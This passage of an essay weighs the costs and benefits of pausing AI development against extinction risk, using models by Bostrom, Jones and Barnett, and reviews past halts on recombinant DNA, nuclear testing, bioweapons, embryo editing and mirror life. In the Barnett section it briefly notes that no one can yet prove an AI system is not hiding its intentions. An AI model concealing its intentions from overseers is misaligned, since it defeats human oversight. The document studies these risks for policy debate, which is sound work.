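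Estimates of several percent are common for AI. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer phrase that might include outcomes short of extinction. *We're not ready*, an essay whose author normally expects technological progress to be good, puts the chance of a world run by AIs with the wrong aims at 10 to 90% if development continues roughly on its present course.

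These numbers are judgments, not based on anything like the failure record Feynman had for rockets. People who build a technology may exaggerate its power, and people who study extinction probably took it up because they were worried. The public is worried too. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in their survey put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. They also cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was 6%.

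Most participants nevertheless did not want to make preventing extinction society's highest priority. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% for that, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. In one experiment, the researchers first asked people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how people ranked extinction against healthcare or education. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these rankings do not rest mainly on the probabilities people state. A low ranking therefore should not be read as informed acceptance of a 5% risk.

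Nobody in 1492 could have foreseen the epidemics, and the physicists at the Trinity test believed the atmosphere would not burn. A company director who thinks there is a 5% chance that the product will kill everyone cannot use either defence, but can still argue that somebody else would build it anyway, or that a halt would barely reduce the risk.

The benefit of a halt depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. A moratorium that lowered the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million expected lives among people now living, but one that only postponed the same 5% risk would save very few.

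## What halting costs

A moratorium on a dangerous technology can save lives, but if the technology would have cured diseases, some patients will die during the halt who would otherwise have lived. Defenders of past risk-taking rely heavily on this point, because people who refused every earlier risk would also have gone without the medicine, food and power that followed.

### Knowledge as protection

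The physicist David Deutsch makes the broadest version of the argument, claiming that civilizations perish because they lack knowledge. He holds that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, if they learn enough. He calls the precautionary principle blind pessimism, and objects that it treats existing technology as safe, although ordinary ships sink as well as record-breaking ones. Since nobody can foresee every plague, change in climate or enemy, he thinks the best preparation is fast scientific progress and as much wealth as possible.

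One of his examples is Easter Island, whose people he thinks failed because their society could not create new knowledge. In 2024, researchers who sequenced 15 ancient genomes from the island found no sign of the population collapse it had become famous for, which weakens the example. But his general point doesn't depend on it. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before anyone knew how to vaccinate against it, and nobody could deflect an asteroid without rockets.

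Deutsch says the harm from an innovation is always finite, provided the innovation does not destroy the growth of knowledge. Human extinction would end that growth, so his argument doesn't cover a technology that might kill everyone.

The length of a temporary halt also limits the extra danger it creates. Humanity has survived so long that a natural extinction risk as high as 1 in 14,000 a year is very unlikely. Even at that rate, a ten-year delay would add only about a 0.07% chance of extinction. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are more serious threats, but a new technology might make them worse.

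In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary one. It holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and that anyone considering a restriction must count the losses it would cause, including forgone benefits. A longer version puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. It also gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and allows restrictions only against harms that are both severe and significantly probable.

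More is right that restricting a technology has downsides, but that doesn't put the burden of proof on those who propose the restriction. If we should count the harms of acting and of refraining in the same way, neither side should bear a heavier burden. His test of significant probability is also too strict for the worst cases. It might rule out any action against a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, even though such a risk means hundreds of thousands of expected deaths. His principle could support a restriction if the chance were 5%, because he would discount a harm according to how well people could adapt to it, and nobody can adapt to extinction.

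### Pausing electricity

Supporters of a pause on AI often say they favour technology and growth, and make an exception only for AI. Matthew Barnett replies by comparing AI to electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth about tenfold, and most innovation would then come from AI. A pause on AI would therefore hold back nearly everything else, much as a pause on electricity would have held back radio and refrigeration.

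Life without electricity would result from a ban, however, whereas the cost of a pause depends on how long it lasts. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. A one-year pause would then leave people about 7% poorer in every later year than they would be without it (1.02 ÷ 1.10 = 0.93), a loss comparable to a bad recession from which incomes never catch up. A 30-year pause would leave them with about a tenth of the income they would otherwise have had.

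Halting the development of more capable systems might cost less than this, because companies could keep adapting existing ones to factories and robots. Barnett answers that the most prominent proposals would restrict the supply of chips, which robot makers also need. He may well be right about the cost. But nobody in 1880 had a serious reason to think electricity might kill everyone, so the comparison can't show what people would have gained by waiting.

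### One year of delay

How much safety would a year's delay have to buy? Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose a superintelligence would end all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 62 million lives. There are about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million expected lives. The delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by

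62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| The technology would end all deaths | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| It would prevent one death in ten | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| It would prevent no deaths | None | Any cut, if other benefits are ignored |
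| It would end all deaths, and 10¹⁶ future people also count | 62 million | About 1 in 160 million |

If the delay does not improve safety, it leads to up to 62 million deaths and saves nobody. So a moratorium during which nobody does useful safety work is hard to defend, unless the time serves some other purpose, such as setting up inspections.

The first row is close to an upper limit, since no invention would prevent every death at once. It also counts all deaths equally. If the technology cured diseases but did not stop ageing, each person it saved might gain about ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counted in years of life, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points.

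For people now alive, a pause is also worthwhile only up to a certain length. If the risk of extinction is 5%, removing all of it saves 410 million expected lives. At 62 million deaths a year, that many people die in 6.6 years, so a longer pause would lose more lives than it saved. If the risk is 1%, the limit is 1.3 years. These limits assume that the technology would end all deaths, and they would be ten times longer if it prevented only one death in ten.

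Counting future people makes almost any delay that adds safety worthwhile. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett questions the reasoning behind this, which he takes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. The reasoning assumes that people now alive are replaceable, that distant benefits matter as much as present ones, and that twice as many settled galaxies would be twice as good. It also assumes that a civilization delayed by a million years would be as valuable to us as one built soon. Barnett finds this last assumption odd in people who fear that an AI's values will go wrong, since human values could also change a great deal in a million years.

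That objection is a good one against a delay of a million years, but not against a delay of five. Someone who counts future people must also count what they would lose if a halt became permanent. But 10¹⁶ people could still live ordinary lives on Earth without superintelligence, so they would lose less from a permanent halt than from extinction, unless some other disaster killed them first.

### Bostrom's operation

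Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will do so if left untreated, and success would bring many more years of life. He thinks this fits better than the usual comparison with Russian roulette, where someone who declines to play is safe. His paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. This surprised readers who knew him for counting the interests of future generations.

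His simplest model has two options, to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

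which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. Bostrom also considers a person who values each year 3% less than the one before. For that person, ordinary life expectancy is worth about 18 years at today's value, because 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) = 18, where 0.025 is the yearly chance of dying. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the limit falls to about 44%.

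A person can also wait for a safer operation. In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
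| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the row for a 10% yearly fall, another year of research at a risk of 50% lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 percentage points of deaths and is clearly better. The benefit of another year shrinks as the risk falls, until it equals the added deaths at a risk of about 19%, where the best choice is to launch. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is no progress, waiting has no benefit.

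A 19% risk of killing everyone means about 1.5 billion expected deaths. Accepting that risk is the best choice in the model because each person already faces a 2.5% yearly chance of dying. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies similar reasoning to the survival of humanity, which faces a much smaller background danger. If that danger is 0.1% a year and safety again improves by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 1%. Much of the disagreement over timing therefore comes from whether the aim is to save people alive today or the species.

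Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished system of roughly human-level ability, before anyone puts it to wide use. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", therefore often involves reaching that stage sooner and then pausing. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then by 25% over the next year, and slowly after that. For a risk that starts at 20%, the best pause before wide use lasts between zero and 1.3 years in his eight scenarios.

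In another version, tests give the developer some information about how dangerous the system is, so the best launch date depends on the results. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This approach only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom also points out that people's interests conflict. The old, sick and poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can afford to wait. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best launch date is earlier. He rejects the view that 70 years make a full life and more would add little, partly because old people tend to disagree. That view would favour the young and a later launch. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining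 year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, but people so unwilling to give up a few months might also refuse to gamble all their remaining years on an operation.

### What the critics say

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. He objects to Bostrom leaving future generations for later work that may never appear, because readers will treat the current results as advice. He also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a believable guess, but he offers no survey to support it. The model also leaves out the interests of descendants who have not been born, even though many living people care about them.

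Haggstrom's best objection concerns consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but launching the technology would put 8.2 billion people at risk, including those who said no. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A version of this objection also counts against a halt, because a dying patient who wants to take the risk has not agreed to wait. But nobody imposed the patient's disease, while a failed launch would kill people who could otherwise have lived for decades.

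Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general argument on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*. They say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and they think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so that comparison depends on their belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

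When *Optimal timing for superintelligence* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, a commenter complained that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and expected people to quote it anyway as a reason to hurry. The reply was that the person-affecting view need not be right all things considered, but is worth studying as one part of a more complex view. Another critic wanted the paper to state its main assumption more prominently. The reply to this was that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, which is true but doesn't show that they are right to do so.

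Bostrom writes that his models do not imply any particular policy. He is right to be cautious, because the calculations depend on a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which nobody has shown to be achievable.

### Jones and the value of getting richer

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), starts with income instead of lifespan. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

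To compare the two, he needs a price for a year of life. The value Americans typically place on their own safety implies about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the year is worth having. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12%, and it is best to stop at once.

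As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a 1% risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The best choice is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above 7 on a scale where life at today's American standard of living is worth 6. The best choice is then to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the total risk worth taking is about 2%.

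In a second model the danger comes all at once, and people must decide whether to use the AI at all. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for each of three rewards. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

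If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people in rich countries are already close to it. Longer life can justify a larger risk. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and a second century of good life is worth about as much as the first. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that it doesn't matter whether a person dies of cancer or of AI, only how large the total risk of death is.

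The promise of prosperity is a poor reason to risk extinction, at least in rich countries. The case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so Jones expects them to accept more risk. A single cutoff for acceptable risk across the whole world would not reflect this disagreement between rich and poor.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because more future well-being is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation lives longer. The second result depends on adding up well-being over a larger population, and many people would take it as a reason to distrust the method.

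Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He also notes that the model leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers reduce the risk.

The second omission matters most for a moratorium. Suppose the risk is 20%, and a two-year halt would lower it to 10%. Someone who accepts a risk of up to 29% would rather launch now than never. But the halt would lose at most 124 million lives and save an expected 820 million, so that person should prefer to wait. Accepting a high risk is therefore a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but not a short pause that saves more lives than it loses.

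### Whether a halted field would restart

If the field might never restart, halting it risks losing the technology permanently rather than just delaying it. That fear appears in the title of a LessWrong essay, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett describes how a pause could become permanent. A government could write an open-ended ban into law, keep extending a temporary halt, or set standards so strict that nobody could meet them. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months. People who want to protect jobs or dislike change could also help keep a halt going for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. He gives a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

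Two of his reasons are specific to AI. Nobody can currently prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a pause that lasts until developers prove their systems safe could continue for decades. And if chips keep improving during a pause, AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ends, so restarting becomes more frightening the longer people wait.

A small chance that a pause becomes permanent can add more expected delay than the planned pause itself. Suppose a pause is planned to last one year but has a 10% chance of lasting 50. Its expected length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 years. On the most generous view of the technology's benefits, a delay of that length would lead to about 370 million deaths that the technology would have prevented. The pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 4.5 percentage points to offset those deaths.

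Supporters of a halt can reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If a halt turns out to be a mistake, a later government can lift it and engineers can resume the research. For humanity as a whole, this is a strong reason to err on the side of waiting. It is a weaker reason for a patient who will die during the halt, since lifting it later will not bring that patient back.

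Barnett's own evidence also suggests that a ban would probably fail eventually. He argues that cheaper computing would let more and more people build advanced AI, and that any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. His answer to this objection is that enforcing a ban for more than a few decades might take a global police state, which could do lasting damage even after the ban ended. So even if the research is easy to resume, the institutions that enforce a long halt might make it hard to reverse.

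Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause and use its lead over competitors to make its system safer. This pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international one longer still, but the risk that it never ends also grows. A fixed end date would reduce that risk, but the moratorium would then expire even if the technology had not become safer.

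## Technologies that were halted, delayed or left unbuilt

Governments have halted a valuable technology before, so the claim that nobody ever has is false if taken literally. For almost three years from November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons, although all three had designs they wanted to test. It is harder to say how often people have shown such restraint, how long it lasted, and how much they wanted what they gave up.

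### What the surveys collected

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or leave unbuilt a technology that someone had reason to want. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists more than twenty candidate cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog. Some of them don't meet this definition. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine. These cases show that a technology can be long delayed without anyone weighing a danger and deciding to wait.

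The abandoned weapons projects are closer precedents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned work on "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's proposed 10,000-megaton bomb, about 670,000 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by Maas's count, and abandoned most of them.

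The motives behind such decisions are often unclear. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but American cloud seeding over Vietnam stopped in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against it. He also lists Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but the US Air Force put needles into orbit in 1963, and communications satellites then made more unnecessary.

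Maas thinks genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few of the cases on his list. He also argues that the list is probably too short, because people remember the weapons that got built and forget the ones that didn't. When they do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. That is plausible, but nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people tried to stop and couldn't. Without one, we can't work out how often restraint succeeds. Maas concludes only that people should be less pessimistic about restraint, which is about as much as the list can support.

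AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to investigate. So they selected cases because restraint seemed to have worked. They investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

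| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, for COVID-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives |

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three cases, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger researched. He thinks social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators support them. Regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. A few prominent scientists can also influence the direction of a young field. After the editor of a major climate journal broke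 the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than 20-fold in two years.

Korzekwa's main doubt is whether any one company or person had much to gain from these technologies. A trillion-dollar benefit spread over the whole world may be worth very little to any one company. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month sooner. If nobody could capture the benefit, the cases are weak evidence of how a company would behave when it could make a fortune.

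### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 the methods had become easy enough for many laboratories to use.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from tumour viruses. The US National Academy of Sciences backed the letter but had no power to ban anything, and other recombinant DNA work continued. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* overstates this by describing it as an Academy ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

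The scientists who wanted the technology stopped it themselves. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small enough for most people in it to know what the others were doing, and anyone who ignored the request would have risked their reputation and their next grant. As far as we know, everyone complied.

The halt lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then began relaxing them in 1978 as the work proved safer than Berg's group had feared. Patients were using insulin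 from modified bacteria by the end of 1982.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a moratorium that ends once people agree on conditions. It set back companies and researchers very little, because few companies had invested in the field yet and researchers lost only some months of work. Paul Berg's letter calling for the moratorium could restrain only people who cared what he thought. Around the same time, the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to make weapons with the new methods.

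### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the Americans would dispose of their bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet government, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and discuss controls afterwards. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could veto it in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

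*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from the Baruch Plan negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe consider them a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That fits the Soviet objection to the plan. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make more.

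Fallout gave governments another reason to stop testing nuclear weapons. After the Castle Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, people began to worry about radioactive material in milk and in children's bones. The weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, but President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to a pause, and Britain joined them. The moratorium began in November 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. Each side relied on its own seismographs and on sampling the air for radioactive debris. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

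The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, almost without notice, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the record 50-megaton explosion. It must have prepared them while its diplomats were still discussing a permanent ban in Geneva. The United States resumed testing within about two weeks.

Negotiators tried again after the Cuban missile crisis but couldn't agree on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate each year. The Americans wanted seven inspections, and the Soviets offered two or three. So in 1963 the two countries and Britain banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the others' territory, which were those in the air, under water and in space. Members have kept to the ban for more than 60 years, apart from some leaks from underground explosions. But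 the ban moved testing underground more than it reduced it. About 1,500 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most ambitious case. Its members agreed that only the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep nuclear weapons. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these countries comply by counting and measuring their uranium and plutonium. The inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq, discovered after the Gulf War of 1991, and many countries have since given them wider access.

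In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. If Maas's estimated range for the number of nuclear weapons programmes is right, governments gave up 22 to 29 of them, or roughly three-quarters. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The treaty also doesn't fit well with the lesson about fairness, because it openly protects the lead of five countries and nearly every other government signed it anyway. Many of those governments feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own, and some, such as South Korea, had American protection. The treaty is good evidence that latecomers can forgo a powerful weapon. It is no evidence that the countries in the lead will do so, because the five did not hold back themselves. The world's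 stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had spent more than 25 years developing weapons from anthrax and other diseases. He gave up little, because American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and germs are slow to act and hard to aim. His advisers also saw that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

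The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

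AI Impacts calls the Soviet bioweapons program the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. Mutual suspicion also played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they are harder to design for germs than for plutonium, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

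The American halt has lasted more than half a century, as far as outsiders can tell, but the Soviet Union never stopped its program. People who cite the convention as a success are pointing to countries that had little interest in the weapon.

### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. Some researchers want to use it to prevent inherited disease. Most couples at risk already have an alternative, since a clinic can create several embryos and implant one without the harmful gene. This doesn't work for the few couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease.

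In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. That month the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of the technique, through a provision in a yearly budget law that Congress has repeatedly renewed.

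The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the halt in 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had a simpler way to prevent him from passing it on. A third edited child was born the next year. Several American scientists knew of He's plans and did not stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

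After He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two CRISPR pioneers, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Other scientific leaders preferred to work out the conditions for an acceptable first use. The law was already fairly strict. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. Enforcement depends on clinic licensing, on funders and journals refusing the work, and on criminal law in some countries, with no systematic checks for edited children.

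The pressure has since increased. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year American start-ups announced plans to work towards editing embryos, and one of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. By the end of 2025 no birth of an edited child had been confirmed outside He's experiment. That is a respectable record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt, but for most of the period there was little money in it. The start-ups will therefore be a harder test of restraint.

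### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and most key sugars are "right-handed". Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports estimates that doing so would take another 10 to 30 years.

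A mirror bacterium might have few natural enemies. Antibodies, most antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on the shape of molecules, so they might not work on it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife. Lack of food might not stop it, because some bacteria can live on simple chemicals that are identical to their mirror images.

Some of the scientists who now oppose mirror life once hoped to create it, and the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. In December 2024 a group that included former supporters published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Their starting position, summarised in slides on the National Academies website, was that nobody should create mirror bacteria given what scientists now know, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine should continue.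 According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the group did not believe that anyone was still pursuing such bacteria, and several American funders have said they won't pay for the work. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell.

In July 2026 the US government announced that it would stop funding what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, work that makes a biological agent more harmful. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. The policy is dated 20 July (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*) and is expected to take effect in mid-November (Infection Control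 Today, 2026). It covers only federal money. Stopping all such work by American organisations would require a new law, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules.

No binding international ban exists either. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by a co-host of a meeting on the subject in Singapore in late September, says that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. Diplomats and scientists are also discussing legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell and a prohibition through the Biological Weapons Convention. That prohibition would lack inspections, because the treaty has none.

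Supporters of a halt disagree about where research should stop. Much of the dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes proteins in every cell. It could make useful drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and would stop legitimate science early enough that nobody else could complete the remaining steps, even if some useful applications are lost.

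Not everyone accepts that the danger is so large. The biochemist David Perrin notes that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* mentions researchers who question calling for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. But fully testing the danger would require making the organism. Scientists can learn a good deal without making it, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, and some funders are already paying for such experiments.

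Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to come first with mirror life because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. Recombinant DNA researchers, by contrast, could start with weakened bacteria and relax the rules as they learned. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work openly with China and commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects someone else of doing so.

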